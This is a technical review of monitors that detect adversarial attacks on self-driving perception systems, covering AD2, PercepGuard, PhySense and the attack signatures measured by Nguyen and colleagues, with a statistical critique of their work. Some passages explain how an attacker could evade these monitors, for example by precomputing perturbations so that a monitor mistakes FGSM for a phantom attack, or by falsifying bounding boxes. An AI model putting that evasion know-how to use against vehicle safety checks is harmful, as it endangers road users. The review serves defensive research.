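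The hardware measurements probably failed for two reasons. A small change to the pixels barely alters the network's calculations, and the measuring tool covers the entire computer, so background tasks hide any slight difference. Bouhlal and Brust also cite one study that detected up to 99.25% of attacks by counting cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory, and another that found no usable pattern in processor counters. Finer measurements might therefore help. Load and timing should also reveal more about attacks that flood the computer or delay frames, because those attacks directly change processing time and frame rate.

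Different alterations showed up in different image measurements, an early sign of distinct signatures that could help with attribution. Inverted colours shifted the average of each colour channel, blur removed fine detail, and FGSM changed the JPEG error. However, no classifier in the study had to tell one alteration from another, and each was tested only on the type and strength of alteration it was trained on. Bouhlal and Brust give no running time for the monitor. Their hardware logging method would be far too slow for driving because it waits a few seconds after each image for the log to finish.

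### AD2 and three attacks on the camera

In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to detect attacks and identify their type. They first measured how much damage three camera attacks do to complete driving agents in the CARLA simulator.

The first attack uses sound to disturb the motion sensors in a camera's image stabiliser. The stabiliser corrects for shaking that is not happening, which blurs the picture. The electromagnetic attack injects a signal into the camera's circuits and leaves coloured strips across the image. The ghost-object attack digitally changes pixels by at most 4 or 8 brightness levels out of 255, which makes an object detector report many things that are not there. None of the three attacks requires access to the driving agent. Sahu and colleagues simulated all three by altering the camera images and left the lidar and other sensors intact.

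They tested two agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, which both combine cameras with lidar. Interfuser also has a safety controller that restricts its commands. Each agent drove a route of 1,130 metres in dense traffic, and CARLA calculated a driving score:

$$DS = R \times \prod_j p_j$$

$R$ is the percentage of the route the agent completed. Each offence $j$ multiplies the score by a penalty $p_j$, which is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. An agent that finishes the route but runs one red light therefore scores 70.

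Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100, while Interfuser scored 74.2 because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The table gives their scores when the attack altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh.

| Attack | Transfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
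| Ghost objects, 4 levels | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, 8 levels | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interference, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 100.0 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
| Interference, high | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

Continuous blur cut Transfuser's score by more than 99%. Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck about two-thirds of the way along the route. Interfuser covered 9% of the route. Blurring one frame in eleven, or about twice a second, still made Transfuser hit two vehicles.

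The other results are too irregular to rank the attacks. Strong interference in every frame left Transfuser stuck almost at the start, but the same interference in every fourth frame did no harm. Interfuser scored better under three of the interference settings than without an attack. All the figures come from one route and apparently from single runs, and a slight difference in steering can change how other traffic behaves for the rest of the drive.

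The AD2 detector takes six images, the current and previous frames from the left, centre and right cameras. A small image network reduces each one to 64 numbers. A transformer, a type of network that relates each item in a set to all the others, then compares the three camera views, which should match where they overlap. A second transformer compares the current and previous frames, which should differ little because they are a twentieth of a second apart. A final layer assigns one of four labels: normal, blur, interference or ghost objects.

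Sahu and colleagues trained the AD2 detector on 11,210 samples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another. AD2 labelled every test sample correctly, while CyberDet, an earlier detector that they trained for comparison, labelled 98.1% correctly. AD2 has 1.1 million weights, compared with CyberDet's 23.5 million. On a Quadro RTX 5000 workstation graphics card, AD2 took 0.16 milliseconds per sample and CyberDet took 0.26.

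The perfect score came from a test that contained only attack methods the detector had seen in training, and blur and coloured strips look very different from each other. The detector has no label for anything else, so it would have to classify a printed patch or a fogged lens as normal driving or as one of the three known attacks. Sahu and colleagues did not test which. They also assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

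Training on examples of the attacks appears to have been necessary here. Sahu and colleagues also tried two anomaly detectors trained only on clean images. Both detected the blurred frames, but neither could distinguish ghost objects from normal driving. Gasimov's monitor, also trained only on clean images, detected digital perturbations, but those were three to six times larger.

Sahu and colleagues did not test a response either, but they suggest switching to a backup controller that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. This response would be the same for all three attacks.

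### Comparing an object's label with its motion

A detector like AD2 needs new training data whenever someone invents a new attack. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a basic flaw in defences that examine the input. Each defence works against a particular way of altering the image, so engineers have to build another when attackers find a new one. The paper's monitor, PercepGuard, examines the output of perception instead of the image.

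PercepGuard uses the label that the perception software already gives each object, such as "person", and the object's track, which is the series of boxes the software draws around it from frame to frame. People and cars leave different tracks. A person's box is tall and narrow and usually drifts towards the edge of the picture as the vehicle passes, while the box around a car ahead is wider and tends to stay near the centre.

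A small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of the earlier steps, guesses the object's type from the track alone:

$$s_i = R(b_i, s_{i-1}), \qquad c'_i = \arg\max_k\, C_k(s_i)$$

Here $b_i$ is the position, height and width of the box in frame $i$, $s_i$ is the memory after that frame, $R$ is the rule for updating the memory, and $C_k$ is the network's confidence that the object is of type $k$. After at least five frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm if the type it predicts, $c'_i$, differs from the label. It needs little computation, since the published design, with 50 memory units and four numbers per box, works out at about 11,000 weights, a hundredth of AD2's total.

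In the main test, which used recordings of real traffic, Man and colleagues computed patches that made a detector label cars as people. PercepGuard caught more than 99% of these attacks but raised false alarms on 5% of unaltered objects. An adaptive attacker evaded detection more often by designing the patch to also distort the cars' bounding boxes so they looked more like those around a person. With the largest patch, detection fell to 86%.

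To counter this, Man and colleagues added the vehicle's own speed and the object's relative speed to the network's input. The network can then easily reject a supposed pedestrian who stays just ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles an hour. This version caught 99% of adaptive attacks, but the test used simulated CARLA scenes, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. Detection fell to 85% when the attacker could also falsify the vehicle's speed sensor, and to 73% when the attacker controlled the lidar too. Without speed data, a projector powerful enough to alter more than half of the picture reduced detection on the real recordings to 42%.

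PercepGuard also worked outside the simulator. The team fixed a 40-inch screen to the back of a pickup truck, or projected images onto the truck, and filmed it from a car behind. PercepGuard detected 43 of the 45 attacks. The two it missed showed pictures of people while both vehicles were moving at two miles an hour, a normal speed for a pedestrian.

### What an alarm leaves undecided

PercepGuard works regardless of the attack method, but only against attacks that change an object's label. A patch, a projector or a laser can each cause a car to be labelled as a person, and PercepGuard detects all three because the label doesn't match the car's motion. If an attack hides the object completely, PercepGuard has no track to check, as Man and colleagues acknowledge. If an attacker delays the frames, the labels and motion are out of date but still agree. They also agree for a stop sign on a roadside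 screen, which moves through the picture just as a real sign does. A phantom shown for 125 milliseconds would vanish after about four frames, and PercepGuard needs five.

The argument against targeted defences is therefore partly right. A monitor that examines the output needs an addition for each new kind of error, though it doesn't have to be rebuilt for each new way of causing the same error.

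The vehicle may not need to know why an object was mislabelled to respond well in the next second or two. Knowing what the object really is would be more useful. PercepGuard can help by guessing this from the object's track, but Man and colleagues recommend sending the planner a warning rather than an instruction to ignore the object, because some alarms are false.

PhySense, by Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), goes further and proposes a corrected label. It places the objects in a three-dimensional model of the scene and considers their size and texture, their behaviour (such as turning right) and their interactions (such as one car following another). It then looks for the set of labels that fits all of this evidence best. In general form, it minimises

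$$E(y) = \sum_i \psi_i(y_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} \psi_{ij}(y_i, y_j)$$

where $y_i$ is the proposed label for object $i$. The term $\psi_i$ is large when that label fits badly with the object's own appearance and behaviour, and $\psi_{ij}$ is large when two labels fit badly with how the objects interact. On two collections of real driving data and one simulated set, PhySense detected over 99% of wrong labels and corrected 98% of them on average. Yu and colleagues report similar results from 8.6 hours of driving with a Tesla Model 3, with a slight drop when objects blocked one another from view.

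With a correction rate of 98%, identifying the attack adds little to how the vehicle reacts to the mislabelled object. The cause matters more for deciding what the vehicle should trust afterwards. If the wrong label came from a screen on the truck ahead, the danger ends when the truck turns off the road. But an attacker who can rewrite images inside the vehicle could also falsify the bounding boxes that PercepGuard and PhySense use to work out what an object is, and could even choose the "corrected" label.

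Man and colleagues exclude this attacker from their main analysis because someone with such access could change the output of perception directly. That is a reasonable limit for one monitor, but the vehicle still has to find out whether it faces such an attacker. It could use a check like PhySense for the immediate reaction and a separate measurement, such as evidence of tampering on the internal network, to decide how much of the camera's output to distrust.

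### Models of normal vehicle behaviour

A monitor can also learn how the vehicle normally behaves and look for departures, which avoids studying attacks one by one. Abrar and Hariri (2023), in *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tried this on the QCar, a 2.7-kilogram research vehicle. They shone a laser into its depth camera, which measures the distance to obstacles, to keep the car from braking in time.

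The framework starts from a bicycle model, a standard simplification that treats the two front wheels as one and the two rear wheels as one:

$$\dot{\mathbf{X}}(t) = f\big(\mathbf{X}(t), \delta(t)\big), \qquad \mathbf{X} = (v_y, r)$$

The state $\mathbf{X}$ consists of the vehicle's sideways speed $v_y$ and its turning rate $r$, and $\delta$ is the steering angle. Given the current state and steering angle, the model predicts how the state will change. A monitor could compare this prediction with the sensor readings and treat a large difference as a warning, but Abrar and Hariri used the model mainly to decide what to record. They logged speed, steering angle, turning rate, throttle and obstacle distance, among other things, and trained ordinary classifiers to label each moment as normal or abnormal. The training data included both normal driving and recordings of the attack.

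The best of the seven classifiers was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It was right 83.8% of the time and caught 89% of the abnormal samples. Its precision was 80%, which implies false alarms on roughly 22% of normal samples. Abrar and Hariri also report a false-alarm rate of 3.98% with no missed attacks, but those figures come from a single test portion with more than three times as many abnormal samples as normal ones, even though the full dataset is almost evenly balanced. The two results are hard to reconcile, and the 83.8% figure is safer because it comes from the full cross-validation.

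A random forest that takes about ten numbers as input should run easily on a small computer, though the paper gives no running time. A more basic weakness is that the evidence may come too late, because a blinded camera affects the vehicle's motion only once the vehicle has failed to react to something. The evidence is also ambiguous, since a dirty or broken camera could cause the same failure to brake.

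The GuardAI project, which also developed the compressed purifier, is trying to address several of these gaps at once. Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026), in *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*, describe an anomaly-detection framework with four parts. A simulator generates attacks on connected vehicles, an intrusion detection system looks for malicious activity, a third component estimates the AI models' uncertainty, and a fourth analyses 5G network traffic. The intrusion and network components could detect an attacker who doesn't alter the images. The project is also developing a check that compares an object detector with a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, because an attack on one task may not affect the other. The report describes an initial version, and the components have yet to be integrated.

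### What fits between two camera frames

A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers an image every 33 milliseconds. If perception and the monitor share a processor, both must finish within that time to keep up with the camera. In the AdROD experiments, the ordinary detector took about 15 milliseconds per frame (67 frames a second) on a Jetson AGX Xavier. That leaves at most about 18 milliseconds per frame for the monitor, and less if other tasks also need the processor.

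Gasimov and Sahu and colleagues timed their monitors on much faster hardware, so their figures don't show directly what would fit on such a board. They do show how much slower the board could be before each monitor took too long:

- AD2 needs 0.16 milliseconds, so it would fit on a board up to about 110 times slower than the workstation card.
- Gasimov's pixel-only monitor needs 0.3 milliseconds per sign, which allows a factor of 60. With four signs in view, checked one after another, the factor falls to 15.
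- The version with activations adds about 10 milliseconds when the classifier is ResNet-18, which allows a factor of only 1.7. With the slowest combination, at 22 milliseconds, it would not fit even on the original card.

The first two monitors could therefore plausibly run on a vehicle, but the version that uses activations almost certainly could not. The figure for AD2 may be optimistic, because graphics cards work most efficiently on many samples at once and a vehicle has to process each sample as it arrives.

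PhySense uses pipelining, in which different stages of the software work on successive frames at the same time. This lets a slow monitor keep up with the camera, but it doesn't make each result arrive sooner. With three stages of 30 milliseconds each, the monitor would deliver a result for every frame, but always 90 milliseconds after the image arrived. The small research vehicles described earlier have to complete the whole sequence from camera to wheels within 100 milliseconds, so the controller could not wait for that result before acting.

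Some monitors also need several frames of evidence. Man and colleagues calculate that PercepGuard's five frames take 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels about two metres. But their test recordings had only five frames a second, so five frames covered 0.8 seconds. At 30 frames a second, objects would move much less between the first frame and the fifth, and the network might need more frames to tell a person from a car. In 0.8 seconds, the car would travel nearly 11 of the 15 metres it needs to brake.

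False alarms are another reason to wait. In the ship study, the image-based classifier for FGSM wrongly flagged 14 of 3,000 clean photographs. At 30 frames a second, that rate would produce a false alarm about every seven seconds. A monitor could require three alarms in a row, which would add only 67 milliseconds, but this would prevent fewer false alarms than one might expect. Consecutive frames look so alike that a mistake on one is likely to recur on the next.

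| Monitor | Signal | Cost | Diagnostic detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIT density monitor, pixels only | Probability of the image | 0.3 ms per sign on a high-end graphics card | Alarm for one sign image, no cause |
| KIT density monitor with activations | Probability of the image and an internal layer together | 3 to 22 ms per sign on the same hardware | Alarm for one sign image, no cause |
| Ship-detection monitor | Image, model and hardware measurements | No time reported; hardware logging takes seconds per image | Alarm only, though image measurements differ by type of alteration |
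| AD2 | Agreement between three cameras and two frames | 0.16 ms per sample on a workstation graphics card | Names one of three known attacks |
| PercepGuard | An object's label compared with its motion | About 11,000 weights; at least five frames of evidence | Identifies the affected object and suggests its type, but not the cause |
| PhySense | Appearance, behaviour and interactions of objects | Several stages, pipelined to keep up with the camera | Identifies the affected object and corrects its label, but not the cause |
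| Anomaly behaviour framework | Speed, steering, turning rate and obstacle distance | No time reported; a random forest on about ten numbers | Normal or abnormal only |

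## Attack signatures in steering, processing time and frame rate

A driving computer can log its steering commands, processing time per frame and frame rate with almost no overhead. Nguyen and colleagues measured all three on a small vehicle while attacking it in eight ways. They report that each class of attack left a distinct and consistent signature. If that is right, a vehicle could identify an attack without analysing the images, which makes this experiment the most direct argument for attack-aware monitoring.

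Nguyen and colleagues did not build a working monitor. They trained no classifier to recognise the attacks from the measurements, and they state that they deployed no defences. Their evidence that the signatures are distinct is a table and a plot of the same averages.

### Eight seconds under attack

Nguyen and colleagues used two camera-only vehicles, but the measurements in their results table come only from the Yahboom X3. It has the faster computer, a Jetson Orin NX, and wheels with angled rollers that let it move in any direction. The other vehicle, the JetRacer, steers like an ordinary car. The modified ResNet-18 network steers both vehicles.

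Each run lasted 13 seconds, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack. The team made ten runs for each attack and ten with no attack. They kept the lighting within 5% of a set level and logged every frame.

The vehicle's own computer calculated new perturbations from the live camera image, on every frame for FGSM and every third frame for PGD. The other six attacks added noise to the image, replaced it with a synthetic road, replaced the network's steering value, added pauses to the control loop, dropped some frames, or projected false road features into the camera's view.

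Steering deviation is the absolute difference between the steering value in an attacked frame and the average steering value of a complete unattacked run. Processing time and frame rate are measured as percentage changes from the five unattacked seconds at the start of the same run. The table gives means and standard deviations. A negative drop in frame rate means the frame rate rose.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Increase in processing time (%) | Drop in frame rate (%) |
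|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 ± 0.012 | – | – |
| Altered steering value | 0.723 ± 0.708 | 2.1 ± 0.8 | 0.3 ± 0.6 |
| FGSM | 0.272 ± 0.113 | 23.8 ± 6.4 | 21.1 ± 7.0 |
| PGD | 0.419 ± 0.163 | 3,360 ± 267 | 68.5 ± 8.8 |
| Noise added to image | 0.196 ± 0.048 | 8.4 ± 3.1 | 1.2 ± 0.9 |
| Synthetic image | 0.342 ± 0.072 | 9.0 ± 6.6 | 0.8 ± 1.3 |
| Delay | 0.067 ± 0.029 | 1,317 ± 1,984 | 75.4 ± 6.2 |
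| Dropped frames | 0.083 ± 0.056 | 25.3 ± 32.6 | 74.8 ± 3.1 |
| Phantom | 0.274 ± 0.125 | −6.5 ± 3.2 | −4.0 ± 2.8 |

Nguyen and colleagues describe three patterns in these figures. The altered steering value and the phantom produce a control-dominant pattern, in which the steering changes a lot while processing time and frame rate stay close to normal. PGD produces a multi-dimensional pattern, in which it disturbs the steering, overloads the processor and lowers the frame rate. Delay and dropped frames produce a responsiveness-dominant pattern, in which the frame rate collapses and the steering hardly changes. They describe FGSM separately, as having a moderate effect on control, and the two attacks on the input image belong to none of the three patterns.

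The most convincing part of the table is the difference in frame rate between timing attacks and the rest. Delay and dropping attacks cut the frame rate by about 75%, whereas attacks on the image or the steering value, except PGD and FGSM, left it within a few per cent of normal. This difference should appear on other vehicles too, since a frame-dropping attack removes frames by definition, although a milder attack would remove fewer.

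The small steering deviation under the timing attacks is less likely to carry over to faster cars. If a vehicle normally handles 30 frames a second, a 75% drop leaves 133 milliseconds between frames. At one to two metres per second, the vehicle moves only 13 to 27 centimetres between frames, so a stale steering command does little harm. A car at 30 miles an hour moves 1.8 metres in the same time.

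### The cost of computing an attack on the vehicle

PGD made processing take about 35 times as long as normal. Frames without an attack took 17 to 22 milliseconds in an excerpt from the logs, so 35 times as long would be more than half a second per frame. Peak memory use also rose, from 95 megabytes to 178 under PGD and 127 under FGSM.

The extra work came from calculating the perturbation, because the vehicle's processor had to run ten PGD steps as well as drive. Nguyen and colleagues recognise this and describe their PGD attack as a denial-of-service attack too. But they still treat the load as part of PGD's signature, although it depends on where the attacker does the calculation. Once the perturbed image exists, ResNet-18 does the same amount of arithmetic on it as on a clean one.

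The same applies to FGSM on a smaller scale. Nguyen and colleagues list FGSM as leaving the frame rate normal in their qualitative summary of the attacks, as one would expect if the calculation happened elsewhere, but the measured drop was 21%.

An attacker has good reason to compute a perturbation in advance. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) computed a single perturbation for a whole driving video and added it to every frame. The perturbation changed pixel values by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 in simulated videos and 5 in real ones. On the simulated videos, it shifted the steering of two driving networks by an average of 29 and 26 degrees. On real videos, it shifted the steering of a third network by 3.5 degrees. The team tested each perturbation on the same short clip they used to compute it, so these figures best fit an attacker who knows the route and may overstate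 the effect on an unfamiliar road.

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) compared a single perturbation prepared in advance with a new one computed for every frame. Using recorded scenes from a driving benchmark, they tested both attacks on four planners that score a fixed set of candidate paths and follow the best one. DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 0.9% without an attack to 34.7% with the prepared perturbation and 44.3% with the frame-by-frame attack. The gap between the attacks was wider for the most resistant planner, whose collision rate rose from 11.1% to 15.2% with the prepared perturbation and 37.3% with the frame-by-frame attack. But each frame's perturbation took one to two seconds to compute on a desktop graphics card, which is too slow to run the stronger attack live on a moving car with that hardware.

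Applying a perturbation prepared in advance requires only one extra addition per pixel value on the vehicle's computer. The added load would probably be too small to detect, as it was in Bouhlal and Brust's hardware measurements on ship photographs.

A classifier trained on the vehicle data would nevertheless learn to use processing time, because in that data it separates FGSM and PGD almost perfectly from everything else that alters the steering. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, call this kind of shortcut a spurious correlation. They demonstrated it with two detectors of malicious Android apps. When the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores, the detectors caught 96% and 88% of the malicious apps. The web address of Google's store was one of the strongest signs of a harmless app. When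 the malicious apps also came from Google's store, the detectors caught only 85% and 73% of them.

Processing time is still worth monitoring. An intruder who ran PGD on the vehicle would cause the slowdown that Nguyen and colleagues measured, and an unexplained 35-fold slowdown would justify an alarm whatever its cause. However, it would only show that the processor was under an unexpected load, not whether anyone had altered the pixels.

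### Matching FGSM without its computing cost

FGSM and the phantom attack produced almost the same steering deviation, 0.272 and 0.274. The difference is much smaller than the standard deviations of 0.113 and 0.125, so only processing time and frame rate distinguish the two attacks in this data.

Suppose an attacker causes the same steering deviation as FGSM but does the calculation in advance or on another computer. The measurements are then roughly 0.272 for steering, 0% for processing time and 0% for frame rate. A simple monitor could compare these with each row of the table and choose the nearest. Nguyen and colleagues scale each measurement from 0 to 1 when they plot the signatures, and dividing by the largest value in each column does much the same. The distance to a row is then

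$$d = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta s}{0.723}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta p}{3360}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta f}{75.4}\right)^2}$$

where $\Delta s$, $\Delta p$ and $\Delta f$ are the differences in steering deviation, processing time and frame rate.

| Signature | Distance |
|---|---|
| Phantom | 0.05 |
| Synthetic image | 0.10 |
| Noise added to image | 0.11 |
| FGSM | 0.28 |
| No attack | 0.35 |
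| Altered steering value | 0.62 |
| Dropped frames, delay, PGD | more than 1 |

The monitor would identify the FGSM attack as a phantom attack, with FGSM ranking only fourth among the possible matches. Phantom would still rank first if adding the perturbation introduced a small overhead equal to that of the noise attack.

Nguyen and colleagues also provide a table that matches signatures to responses. For a phantom, they recommend looking for road features with unexpected shapes, checking that features persist from frame to frame, comparing the scene with known landmarks, and cross-checking against lidar or radar. These are sensible ways to find a false lane line, but FGSM adds no lane line or other object, and the test vehicles have no lidar or radar. A monitor that treated FGSM as a phantom would search the scene for a projection while the network kept steering by altered images. For FGSM,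 the table recommends filtering the image lightly, using an adversarially trained network and driving cautiously.

Even correctly identifying the attack might not have helped much. Bouzidi and colleagues tried three lightweight filters against their attack. The best, spatial smoothing, reduced the loss in DiffusionDrive's driving score from 58% to 33%, but the filters recovered little or none of the lost score on the other three planners.

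The match depends partly on how the monitor scales the measurements. If it divides each difference by that row's standard deviation instead, the closest match is the synthetic image, which has no entry in the response table. The phantom comes second and FGSM's own row fifth. The example also assumes that the steering deviation stays at 0.272. FGSM calculates a new perturbation for each image, so an attacker who wants exactly the same effect has to send the frames to another computer and back, which takes time. Using a single prepared perturbation avoids this delay but would probably produce a different deviation.

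### What remains when processing time is normal

Several other attacks have near-normal processing times and frame rates. Processing became 6.5% faster during the phantom attack, but a projected image can't speed up ResNet-18. Something else must have changed between the first five seconds of a run and the last eight, perhaps the processor's clock speed, so processing time can change by a few per cent for reasons unrelated to the attack. The increase for the altered steering value (2.1%) is smaller than the change during the phantom attack, and the increases for added noise (8.4%) and the synthetic image (9.0%) are not much larger.

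The remaining measure, steering deviation, has overlapping ranges. If the values in each row are normally distributed, even the best rule for telling a phantom from a synthetic image by steering deviation alone would be right only about two-thirds of the time.

Altering the steering value causes by far the largest average deviation, but the standard deviation is almost as large as the average, and the size of the deviation depends on the value the attacker chooses. The vehicle could identify this attack much more reliably by comparing the value that leaves the network with the value that reaches the controller. Any difference means that something changed the value on the way. A phantom would leave the two values equal. Nguyen and colleagues include a comparison of this kind among their proposed countermeasures, but it is not one of the three measurements in their signatures.

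A monitor on the road would also have trouble measuring steering deviation. The experiment compared steering under attack with the average steering on the same track without an attack, and a car on an unfamiliar road has no such recording. The car can detect that it is steering left, but it needs a map, another sensor or a second network to work out whether the road also goes left. The deviation on the small vehicle is therefore a good measure of how much harm an attack did, but it says little about what a monitor could observe.

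### How strong the attacks were

A steering signature also depends on how much the attacker changes the image. Nguyen and colleagues let FGSM and PGD change each pixel value by up to about 57 brightness levels. The limit was this high because they set the attack budget to 1 after the software had divided the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by about 0.225. Researchers more commonly set the budget on the raw pixel scale and then convert it for the network, as *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) does in tests on financial images.

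For comparison, Bouzidi and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 brightness levels, and Zhang and colleagues allowed 2 or 5. Nguyen and colleagues call their FGSM and PGD perturbations imperceptible, but a change of 57 levels can't be. The excerpt from their logs shows a different budget of 0.3, or about 17 levels, and it isn't clear which runs used which value.

At more usual strengths, FGSM might leave hardly any steering signature. When Zhang and colleagues tested it with the same limits as their own method, it shifted the steering by only about one degree on average. So the deviation of 0.272 describes FGSM at one unusually high strength. At a tenth of that strength, FGSM could produce a deviation much closer to the one in the table's no-attack row, and a more efficient method could produce almost any of the steering deviations in the table.

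The PGD settings are unusual in the opposite direction, because the ten steps of 0.01 on the vehicle could cover only a tenth of the budget. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) warns that steps that are too small can leave the effective budget far below the stated one. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used a more typical set-up to attack a network that recognises clothing, with a random start followed by 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. Those steps could together cover five times the budget, so the attack could reach any point in the allowed range.

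On the vehicle, the random start hides this problem, because it moves each pixel value by 29 brightness levels on average and the gradient steps then add less than 6. The gradient steps may still have caused more of the steering error, because changes along the gradient add up while random changes tend to cancel out. Running the random start alone would show which had the larger effect. The separate noise attack is the nearest equivalent in the table, but it used a different kind of noise and added it before cropping and rescaling.

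The slow processing probably did not cause PGD's steering deviation either. The delay and dropping attacks reduced the frame rate even more but produced deviations below 0.1, compared with 0.419 for PGD.

The FGSM and PGD rows may not be a fair comparison of the two methods, even though both attacks had a nominal budget of 1. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) reports an example from small networks that read handwritten digits. At the same nominal budget, FGSM lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 23 percentage points, while an attack that scaled the gradient differently lowered it by less than 6.

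### Intervals that don't match ten runs

Nguyen and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval for each mean. With ten runs, the interval should extend 0.72 standard deviations on either side:

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{0.975,\,9}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{10}} = \bar{x} \pm 2.26\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{10}} \approx \bar{x} \pm 0.72\,s$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean, $s$ is the standard deviation and $t$ is the usual correction for a small sample. Many of the published intervals match this formula, but several do not. The last column of the table below shows how many runs would produce the published interval.

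| Measurement | Published interval | Interval for ten runs | Runs that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, steering | 0.015 to 0.021 | 0.009 to 0.027 | about 60 |
| FGSM, steering | 0.220 to 0.324 | 0.191 to 0.353 | about 20 |
| PGD, steering | 0.320 to 0.518 | 0.302 to 0.536 | about 13 |
| Phantom, steering | 0.226 to 0.322 | 0.185 to 0.363 | about 28 |
| Phantom, processing time (%) | −8.1 to −4.9 | −8.8 to −4.2 | about 18 |
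| Delay, processing time (%) | −1,104 to 3,738 | −102 to 2,736 | about 5 |

The team may have run some attacks more times and excluded outliers from others, but the number of runs that fits the intervals differs even within a single row. FGSM's intervals for processing time and frame rate fit ten runs, while its steering interval fits twenty.

The most serious inconsistency concerns the delay attack. The table marks its increase in processing time as significant at the 0.001 level, but the interval for that increase includes zero, so the data are compatible with no increase. A t-test on the published mean and standard deviation gives a p-value of about 0.07 with ten runs and about 0.2 with five. The 75% drop in frame rate shows that the attack slowed the vehicle, but its effect on processing time varied too much to serve as a signature.

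The altered steering value produced the largest average deviation in the experiment, but the table does not mark it as significant. The table is probably right in this case, because the same kind of test gives a p-value of about 0.01, which is not significant after correcting for the comparison of eight attacks.

This matters for the smaller differences in steering, where the published intervals for FGSM and the phantom attack are too narrow for averages of ten runs. It doesn't change the large effects, such as PGD's load on the processor or the loss of frames under the timing attacks.

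### Low light, higher speed and another vehicle

Nguyen and colleagues also noted that low light and higher speed altered the signatures. Below 50 lux, roughly the light in a dim room, the vehicle drove less well even without an attack, and the signatures changed and became harder to measure. Above three metres per second, only about seven miles an hour, the unattacked steering became less steady, so the effect of an attack stood out less.

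The attack signatures also varied with the vehicle. PGD's processing overhead was 27% lower on the Yahboom than on the JetRacer, which has a slower graphics processor. If the 3,360% increase on the Yahboom includes that reduction, the JetRacer's increase was about 4,600%. The JetRacer was 18% more susceptible to altered steering values, and the two cameras produced different amounts of noise. A monitor's thresholds would therefore have to be set separately for each vehicle, even though both run the same network.

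A much faster computer could remove the drop in frame rate from the PGD signature, though processing time would still rise sharply. The team estimates that an attacked frame needs about 23 times the computation of a normal one. If the network took one millisecond to process a normal frame, an attacked frame would take about 23 milliseconds, which is less than the 33 milliseconds between frames of a 30-frame-a-second camera.

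Safety mechanisms sometimes changed the outcome too. In 2.1% of trials, frame dropping caused timeouts that triggered an emergency procedure. In 1.8%, altered steering values triggered built-in limits, and the vehicle switched to more cautious control. PGD had almost no effect on steering in 3.2% of trials. These percentages can't come from ten runs per attack, because they require at least 47, 55 and 31 trials respectively. They may cover both vehicles or several attack settings.

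### How to test whether the signatures are separable

The most useful first step would be to separate the effects of the perturbation from the effects of computing it. Researchers could compare four conditions: normal driving, a prepared perturbation with no extra load, PGD running on the vehicle with its result discarded, and PGD running with its result used. If the third condition matches the PGD row in Nguyen and colleagues' results table in everything except steering, the extra load is a sign of the computation, not the perturbation. Nguyen and colleagues describe control runs that went through an attack procedure without altering anything, which is close to the third condition, but their table has no row for these runs.

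Each attack would also need to be tested at several strengths, from a change of a few brightness levels to the 57 used here, and from an occasional late frame to a 75% loss. A signature that holds at only one strength identifies that setting, not the type of attack. The researchers could train a classifier on some strengths and test it on the others.

Each run should go entirely into either the training set or the test set, because consecutive frames from one run are nearly identical and a classifier trained on half of them will easily recognise the rest. Arp and colleagues call this kind of leak data snooping, and found it at least partly present in 73% of the 30 security papers they reviewed. Testing on a different track, in different lighting or with the other vehicle would be harder and more informative.

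*Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) shows how to report such a test. In its experiment, a classifier had to identify which of eight driving-like workloads an ordinary computer was running from readings such as temperature, clock frequency and graphics-processor power. It was right 95.8% of the time in cross-validation, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The paper also includes a confusion matrix, a table of which workloads the classifier mistook for which, and results for each type of reading alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, clock frequency scored 0.79, temperature 0.73 and timing only 0.30. The same breakdown for the vehicle would show how accurately attacks can be identified without processing time, and whether FGSM, phantoms and synthetic images can still be told apart.

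The classifier would have to work on short stretches of data. The results table gives averages over eight seconds, in which a car at 30 miles an hour travels 107 metres. Accuracy after 0.2, 0.5 and 1 second would be far more relevant to a vehicle that needs 15 metres to brake. The test should also include long periods of ordinary driving, because attacks are rare. Arp and colleagues describe a detector that catches 99% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If there is one attack for every hundred normal cases, this detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones.

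Ten runs per attack would be too few to show that a classifier identifies attacks reliably. Even if it identified all ten correctly, its true error rate for that attack could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the error rate is below 5% would take 59 independent runs without a mistake, for every attack and in each set of conditions where the monitor has to work.

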